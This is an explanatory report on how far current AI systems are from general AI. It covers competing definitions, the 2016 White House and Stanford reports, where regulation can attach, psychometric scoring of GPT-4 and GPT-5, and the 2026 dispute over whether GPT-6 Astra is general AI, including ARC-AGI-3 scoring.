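# How far current AI is from general AI, which applications are new, and what regulation should target

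## The three questions and how they were answered in 2016

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Narrow AI does one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Governments considering rules for AI repeatedly face the same three questions: how far present systems are from general AI, which applications are new and which only improve on old ones, and whether rules should target current technology or future systems. The White House answered all three in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. The report drew on five public workshops and 161 written comments.

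### The White House report

The Council said narrow AI had made remarkable progress in areas such as strategic games, translation and image recognition. It defined general AI as a future system whose behaviour would appear at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks", and saw "a broad chasm" between the two. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by widening narrow systems and had made little progress, and each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. The Council therefore agreed with what it took to be the consensus of experts in private industry, that general AI was at least decades away. The cover letter called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

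The footnotes give good reasons to treat that estimate as uncertain. One cites a review of past technology forecasts, which found that predictions reaching more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. In another, expert estimates for the arrival of general AI range from 2030 to centuries away. The Council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, only four years after the end of the cover letter's 20-year window.

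Officials had asked researchers what signs would show that general AI was approaching. Some named a single system that could handle broad, loosely structured work, such as a robot as capable as a person at routine housecleaning. Others looked for one method that could replace several. The most common technical answer was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another quickly. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might soon learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. Large language models can now do all of these translation and writing tasks without separate training for each, so at least one of the 2016 signs has appeared.

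On new applications, the Council treated AI mostly as a component that companies were adding to products the law already covered. It said that if a risk fell within existing rules, officials should first ask whether those rules dealt with it, then whether to adapt them, and should count the risks AI removes as well as those it adds. People who submitted comments generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

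The Council concluded that long-term worries about super-intelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It gave two arguments. The first was that general AI was still far off. The second was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the worries were justified, because the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on the rest. If the second argument is sound, it holds even for someone who expects general AI soon. But if some precaution is worth taking only when powerful systems are coming, the second argument fails, and the conclusion rests entirely on the estimate that general AI is far off.

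Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the report on different grounds. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to its remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that the authors had understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. His objection is more about how much AI will matter than about when it will arrive, and even a distant event can deserve attention now if its effects are large enough.

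The Council used cars and drones as its worked example. American roads had about one death per 100 million vehicle miles, and the Council called matching that record a formidable challenge for automated vehicles. At that rate, most of the difficulty lies in rare events. A skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, for example, and a machine has to handle many such cases correctly even though few appear in its training data.

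Regulators started with tight limits or guidance, which they would revise as evidence came in. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow widespread non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, at 400 feet or lower, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. It planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely. For cars, the Department of Transportation issued a 15-point safety assessment as guidance for manufacturers and a model policy for the states, and reviewed its existing powers, such as exemptions for unusual designs. None of this required a view on general AI, but cars and drones are favourable examples for the Council's position because everyone knows in advance what they are for.

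### Stanford's panel on regulating "AI" as such

A month earlier, a panel of 17 experts convened by Stanford University's long-running One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence had come to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The panel found that no "general purpose" AI existed. Every application, it wrote, took years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". The panel agreed that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition (it "isn't any one thing") and the risks differ greatly from one domain to another. Different industries would need their own rules over time, and government would need enough expertise to write them.

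One of the two reasons still holds, because a hospital and a stock exchange face different risks whatever software they run. The other, that AI is not any one thing, is weaker now because it assumed that engineers built each system separately, and much of the industry no longer works that way. People can use one general-purpose model for many tasks, such as drafting contracts in one office and writing software in another. Legislators can identify such a model in a law even if nobody can define AI. The panel had also expected advances to arrive gradually and build on what existed, though it allowed that small improvements in technique, computing power or data could occasionally lead to "game-changing applications".

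### Three kinds of definition

Measuring how far current AI is from general AI requires a definition of general AI. In *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) wrote that 100 AI experts would probably give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. Most definitions that matter for policy are based on one of three things: cognitive abilities, paid work or learning.

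Definitions by ability, including the White House's, require a machine to match the full range of the human mind's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They call this "human-level AI" and distinguish it from "economy-level" AI, because one educated person does not have the combined know-how of all professions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose comparing machines on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, so having many strengths is not enough to meet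 this kind of definition. Morris and colleagues note that it remains difficult to specify which tasks and which people to use for the comparison.

Definitions by work are attractive because they measure AI against something outside the laboratory, the work people pay for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined general AI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the charter to 2018. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to other work. The set of "economically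 valuable" tasks therefore changes as automation proceeds, which moves the threshold for general AI further away. OpenAI has since become less specific. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission of making general AI benefit all of humanity but did not define the term.

Some definitions of intelligence are based on learning rather than skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and a given amount of experience, into new skills. A fair test therefore has to control for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new problems differ from those it has met. Two systems with equal scores can differ greatly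 in intelligence if one needed a thousand examples and the other needed three. Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree, tied to a range of tasks. For example, people navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three, and are close to helpless in four.

That last observation has become an objection to the whole vocabulary of general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions based on human ability because human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way". Chollet accepts much of the premise, calling human abilities general "only in a limited sense", but concludes that human tasks are the right reference because they are the only range anyone can assess at present. The objection matters less to lawmakers than to theorists, because lawmakers want to know whether a machine can do what people do and care little whether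 "general" is the right word for it.

Whether a system counts as general AI depends on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are general AI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against several types of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on ability profile or learning efficiency, and the result was inconclusive under definitions based on work because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure it. It also shows why a statute that applied to "general AI" without defining it would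 give great power to whoever interprets the term.

Definitions that agree on what to count can still require different levels of performance. Morris and colleagues grade performance by percentile among skilled adults. On their scale, the common definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, corresponds to the 50th percentile over a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's wording better fits the 99th.

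### What a system can do and how widely people use it

Both 2016 reports moved freely between what AI could do and what it was doing in the world. Morris and colleagues separate the two. They argue that showing a system can perform the required tasks should be enough to call it general AI, because requiring deployment would bring in legal, ethical and social obstacles unrelated to ability. For example, a machine that could replace most accountants would have that capability even in a country that banned its use.

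Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path further. Invention produces a new method, such as a better language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Diffusion is the social process by which the product spreads, as firms change their habits, staff and procedures around it. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, someone trains a model, someone builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms then have to adopt the tool. Diffusion can be slow. Electric dynamos spread for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station before they made factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factory floor.

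A single figure for "AI use" can also mislead. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Neither number measures capability. People make the reverse mistake when they read a high examination score as evidence that a profession is about to change. Burnell and colleagues likewise caution that their own tests cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where it is meant to be used.

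The distinction matters for regulation because a rule that depends on capability can bind a developer before anyone has used the product, while a rule that depends on use cannot.

### Four tests of novelty

Legal scholars have long asked when a new technology needs new law. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses argued that technological change raises a few recurring legal problems. It can create conduct that calls for special rules, leave people unsure how existing rules apply, make a rule cover too much or too little, or make it obsolete. On this view, an invention raises a legal problem only when existing rules don't fit it, however ingenious it is. Ryan Calo, who sat on the Stanford panel, proposed a stricter test in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He considers a technology exceptional when its arrival in ordinary life requires systematic change to law or legal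 institutions to preserve, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values.

Bennett Moses and Calo both start from the law. Adding questions about the machine and the people around it helps when comparing applications as different as a driverless taxi and a mathematical proof. The following list, in this form, is original to this report.

1. Is the technique new?
2. Does a machine now do the task at useful reliability, where only people did it before?
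3. Does a responsible human drop out?
4. Does existing law give no answer, or a wrong one?

The novelty of a technique is the weakest reason for new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor report on about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores and insurance. Most use regression, a statistical method many decades old. These applications still raise serious questions of fairness, and a law written for "advanced AI" could fail to cover them at all.

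An application, unlike a demonstration, has to work reliably. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave physicians many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. By the second test, the tool was not yet a new application, regardless of its sales.

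The third test matters because much of the law depends on identifying a responsible person. The Stanford panel imagined a machine that removes an appendix by itself and asked who would have to pass the medical boards. Civil courts generally compensate only for injuries that someone could have foreseen, so if a system behaves in a way its designers did not expect, a blameless victim may bear the loss. Criminal law is stricter because it usually requires intent. The 2016 drone rule avoided these questions by requiring a licensed operator to be in charge of every flight.

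The fourth test is separate from the others because the law can still work when a human is no longer involved. By 2016 the American road safety regulator had already interpreted old wording to mean that a self-driving system, rather than anyone in the car, could count as the "driver". But interpretation has limits, and an answer can be clear but wrong, as when a rule requires a control that makes sense only for a human hand.

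### Where a rule can attach

If a new rule seems necessary, lawmakers have to choose what it applies to. Use-based rules depend on what the AI is used for. American law in 2016 was largely use-based, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing AI in medical devices and the Securities and Exchange Commission overseeing it in trading. Developer-based rules place duties on the company that builds the system, such as following set engineering practices or reporting accidents. Model-based rules apply to a trained model regardless of how it is used, and may require tests before release. Because nobody can directly inspect a model for danger, these rules use a proxy, often the amount of computation used in training. One statute can combine all three kinds of rule.

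Before general-purpose models existed, the Stanford panel had already identified the central difficulty in deciding what to regulate. Programmers build software from library components, which come from many suppliers and are not tied to any one application. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every supplier to the standards of the rarest and most critical use, but unwise to let unregulated components into safety-critical products. A general-purpose model is such a component on a very large scale. Use-based rules fall on the hospital or bank that adopts the model, not on its maker, even though the adopter may know little about how it works. Model-based rules apply to the maker but cover harmless and dangerous uses alike. They also require measuring what a model can do, which is difficult because, as Burnell and colleagues describe, the abilities people attribute to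 a model depend partly on the harness, the software around it that supplies tools and instructions. A regulator could test a model and find it safe, and a customer could make it more capable the next week by changing the harness.

Regulation is also hard to time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The Stanford panel acknowledged both problems. It wrote that nobody could foresee the effects of future AI perfectly, so governments would have to keep re-evaluating their policies, and that near-term design and policy decisions would probably have long-lasting influence.

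The staged approach to drones is one way to handle the dilemma. It works when a regulator can confine a technology to small trials and learn from them cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly fairly relaxed about AI because they expect it to take decades to spread in the areas where mistakes do the most harm, which would give institutions time to watch and adjust. Their reasoning depends on their view that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, much less when developers build it. If a model can do serious harm in the hands of its first few users, or inside the laboratory, slow adoption by everyone else gives institutions little extra time.

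### From distance to policy

The distance argument of 2016 was that general AI is far off, so government should regulate only present uses. This conclusion requires two further assumptions. The first is that systems well short of general AI pose no danger that calls for rules on the model or its developer. Yet Altman allows that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and a model could do that without meeting any of the definitions above. The second is that lawmakers would have enough warning to act once general AI was closer, which Collingridge doubted. Anyone who argues for regulating models because general AI is close or has already arrived also has to show that rules on models would prevent more harm than rules on uses.

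## Scoring AI models against tests of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, a paper published by 33 researchers in October 2025, compares AI models with a well-educated adult using ten sets of tests. A score of 100 percent means general AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57 percent. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores are out of date. The method is still in use, though people still disagree about how to add up the scores.

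### The theory and the tests

The scale is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. For over a century, researchers have given people large sets of mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together, from which they infer a shared underlying ability. CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers. In the version by Kevin McGrew, one of the 33 authors, the bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities and the middle layer has 16 broad ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The top layer is a single general factor, g, which reflects the fact that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

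Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each one 10 percent of the total. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. In people, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other tests, which would justify giving it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues were not confident that the same holds for machines, so they weighted all ten domains equally.

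Each domain consists of smaller tests worth between one and six points. Some come directly from psychology. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person sees a grid of shapes and works out which shape is missing. The AI test uses specially written, private sets of these puzzles in pictures and in words. In each format, a model earns one point for reaching the human median, or two for reaching the 90th percentile. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes without warning. A model earns one point for making fewer than 15 errors.

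Other points depend on school examinations or existing AI benchmarks. A model earns both points for science if it gets top marks in Advanced Placement exams in two sciences. American students take these exams at the end of secondary school. The model earns both points for arithmetic if it scores above 95 percent on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. For long-term memory, a tester might ask the model to summarise the ending of a draft of a novel it saw the day before.

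Since most of these tests have pass marks, a percentage on this scale is a count of tests passed, not a measure of how far a model is from general AI. Going from 57 to 67 may be much harder than going from 27 to 37. The paper specifies tasks instead of a fixed dataset and acknowledges that different graders could reach different totals. This makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but it also makes scores from different graders harder to compare.

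### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 could do

The table gives the points each model earned, out of ten per domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
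| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 points of the 30-point gap between the two models, and sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment, for another 10. The models scored the same on speed and both kinds of long-term memory. On retrieval, both could produce ideas fluently but often hallucinated, stating falsehoods with confidence.

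Both models scored zero for storage because their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, did not change after training, so neither could retain new information between sessions. Users work around this by putting everything relevant into the context window, the text a model can process at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

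Nobody appears to have published a score on this scale for any model released in 2026. The authors' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses the 2025 figures. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, which is no longer current, would do better with a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent in every domain.

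### One zero and the choice of average

A plain average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and replaces the plain average with a generalised mean:

AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, s_i is the score in domain i from 0 to 100, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is used as its value at p = 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score.

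The table below applies the formula to GPT-5's profile. The first results column uses GPT-5's actual memory storage score of 0, and the others show the results if it had scored 1 or 30 out of 100, with all other scores unchanged.

| p | Storage = 0 (actual) | Storage = 1 | Storage = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 50 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 39 | 45 | 56 |
| 0 | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| −1 | 0 | 9 | 49 |

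When p is positive, the zero adds nothing to the sum but still counts as one of the ten domains, so the result is the generalised mean of the other nine scores multiplied by (9/10)^(1/p). That factor is 0.9 at p = 1, 0.81 at p = 0.5 and 0.66 at p = 0.25, and it approaches zero as p does. At p = 0, the zero makes the whole product zero. When p is negative, a score close to zero adds a very large term to the sum, and raising the sum to the power 1/p then gives a very small result.

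Fourati reports slightly different numbers because he started from an earlier total of 58 percent for GPT-5 and replaced zeros with a very small constant so that the formula would still work. He gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, which would fall towards zero with a smaller constant. His headline measure, the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, is 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4. He notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results of roughly 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support for his measure, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit.

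Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the objection. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its worst part, and warn that a system with a total of 90 percent but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. A system with perfect scores in the other nine domains and a true zero for storage would get only about 36 percent on Fourati's combined measure. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

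The strict averages also have problems. The table shows that a single point out of 100 in one domain moves the geometric mean from 0 to 39, so the result depends on whether a tester scores a very poor performance as 0 or 1. It also depends on how finely the researcher divides the abilities. When Fourati applied a geometric mean within each domain, GPT-5's auditory score fell from 60 to nearly zero, because the model had failed the small tests of rhythm, musical judgment and speech sounds. People with general intelligence can fail the strict rule too. A deaf person, for example, might score close to zero for auditory processing.

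The word "general" fits a minimum standard for each ability better than any average, provided the standard covers only abilities that a general intelligence needs. By that standard, GPT-5 was not general AI. Aguilera Briones reaches the same conclusion because the definition requires parity with humans across the full profile of abilities. An average is more useful for tracking progress, since a minimum would have shown no change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

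Neither a model's average score nor its lowest score tracks specific dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to run cyberattacks on power grids could arrive before general AI, and such a model might still score zero for memory storage.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists validate a test on a sample of the people it is meant for. As *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, they check that it gives consistent results (reliability) and measures what they intend it to measure (validity). Neither check covers machines. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed specifically for AI, argues that researchers cannot treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's until they establish measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in people and in AI models.

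The clearest failures come from questionnaires about attitudes and personality. A well-designed questionnaire states some items in reverse, so that someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I avoid parties". *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 language models and 29 psychological instruments. People's answers to the two kinds of item correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should, but the models' answers correlated positively (0.61 to 0.81), which suggests that the models tended to agree with a statement whichever way it was worded. Such response bias explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes another study, in which the ranking of models by their scores on human tests did not match their ranking by behaviour.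 For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

Unlike questionnaires, however, ability tests have right answers, so a model can't score well by agreeing with everything. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) offers better evidence about these tests. Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors. The paper reports that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven-style puzzles when they received a description in words instead of a picture. It also describes an engineer who enlarged puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark without changing their logic. The models did much worse on the larger versions, though a person would hardly notice the difference. A low score on these puzzles, which would suggest weak reasoning in a person, may instead reflect a model's difficulty in processing images.

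Tests of short-term memory can overstate a model's ability. Repeating a list of words is hard for people because human working memory is small, but a language model still has the entire list in its input. GPT-4 earned full marks for textual working memory, but this is weak evidence of how well it would keep track of a changing situation.

It is also uncertain whether g, the general factor at the top of the CHC hierarchy, applies to machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the debate about general AI has largely ignored psychology's definition of general intelligence. Models that do well on one test often do well on others, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite research linking many of these abilities to the amount of computation used in training. Such a shared cause need not resemble g in people.

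These problems weaken any attempt to infer an underlying ability from a score. They matter less when the test is a sample of the task the model will be used for, because an assistant that cannot recall last week's instructions has a practical defect, whatever the cause.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and breadth separately instead of giving a single total. Todd gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of strong performance on a narrow task, and the early language model GPT-2 as perhaps general but weak. Performance is graded by percentile, with "competent" starting at the median skilled adult and "expert" at the 90th percentile. According to Todd, even the 2025 update placed current systems at "emerging", the level below competent. Rating breadth separately prevents a system that excels at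 a narrow task from being classed as general. But the framework has no fixed list of tasks, so two people can apply it to the same model and disagree.

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues fills in part of that list. Eight of its ten faculties are basic, including attention, learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The authors propose a protocol in three stages:

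1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and independent auditors.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people the system outperforms, together with the uncertainty.

The second stage corrects a weakness in the Hendrycks scale, whose pass marks come from many sources, often without a group of people who took the same test under the same conditions as the AI. In the third stage, the standard is to beat the human median in every one of the ten faculties, so a high score in one can't offset a low score in another.

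The protocol has not yet produced a published profile of a real model. The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and in March 2026 they launched a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data scientists, to build the missing tests. They also warn that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark from November that tests for this problem by checking whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and small changes.

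### Are vision and memory nearly solved?

Khoja and Hiscott argue that AI needs little further progress to get from GPT-5's score to one above 95 percent. They sort advances into three kinds: ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They think ordinary engineering is enough to close every gap but one.

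For vision, Khoja and Hiscott rely on trends. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent in 2025, against a human average of 88.9 percent. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can judge if a video is physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise that score too. They had no trend to support this, and acknowledge that researchers such as Yann LeCun think machines may need more fundamental advances to understand how the physical world behaves.

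Memory storage was the exception, as Khoja and Hiscott thought it needed one standard breakthrough, possibly a way of making lasting updates to a model's weights during use. Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

Others see continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, as a deeper obstacle. For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what current systems lack. Some said general AI would be impossible without continual learning, and AISI noted that current systems arguably have no natural mechanism for it. AISI does not say how many experts had these doubts, but they carry extra weight because most of the experts interviewed believed that scaling up language models could be enough to reach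 general AI.

Evidence from 2026 supports the optimists on learning within a session. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, with a standard harness (the software around the model). It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. But *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September assessment by the consultancy Forrester, notes that Astra loses what it learns in a run when the run ends.

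Part of the disagreement is about what counts as memory. The software around a model can save notes to a file and supply them the next day without changing the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion, a workaround for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and take no position on how it remembers. By their standard, a system with good enough notes could pass a memory test without any breakthrough. Learning a skill is a harder test of note-taking, because new employees improve with practice in ways that are difficult to write down. If notes can produce the same improvement over several months of work, the remaining problem is engineering; otherwise, models will probably need some way to change their weights as they work.

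## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general AI has arrived

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 started a public argument about what counts as a model's memory. OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, both said that general AI had arrived. The strongest evidence for this view was Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games. That performance depended heavily on how much of its earlier thinking the model could keep.

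### The claims and the replies

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached general AI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

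The AGI Society, a scholarly association, pointed out on 10 September that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. In March, Huang had described general AI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, as Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, but he did not mention this definition in September. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

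That remark appears in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), for which Information Age also interviewed two Australian researchers. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, did not believe Astra was general AI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. Walsh's prediction is the more useful reply because someone can check it. Johnson's objection defeats Huang's claim, but it would apply equally to a much better system. The lack of a stable definition also makes it just as hard to support a confident denial that Astra is general AI.

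Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. Huang clearly does, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but does not show that the claim is wrong.

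The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It found that no test was generally accepted and that nobody had yet directly tested Astra for many of the proposed abilities. It also warned against crediting one model with another's work. Days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

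Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Roytburg that general AI should raise real interest rates, by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of economic growth. Real rates hardly moved in response to Astra's release. This is evidence about what investors expect, and they could be wrong about what Astra can do.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is based on Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. By the foundation's definition, a general AI could learn every skill that people can learn, and would be just as efficient at learning them.

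*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games come without instructions, and the player has to work out what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

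The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

To set a human standard, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game for the first time, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

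ARC Prize calculates a model's score in four steps:

1. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they used and takes the median. This is the human baseline, h.
2. It counts the model's actions, a, and gives the level a score of (h/a)², with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline.
3. It averages the levels within each game, giving the fifth level five times the weight of the first. A model that finishes only three of five levels can get at most 6/15, or 40 percent.
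4. It averages the scores of all the games.

The score for a level is the square of the baseline number of actions divided by the number the model takes, so a model that takes 20 actions against a baseline of 10 gets 25 percent. The foundation also stops a model at five times the baseline, and a level finished at that limit earns (1/5)², or 4 percent. A model that finished every level that slowly would score 4 percent overall, so a score below 1 percent means that the model left most levels unfinished.

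### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

All the leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to turn this into a rule. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

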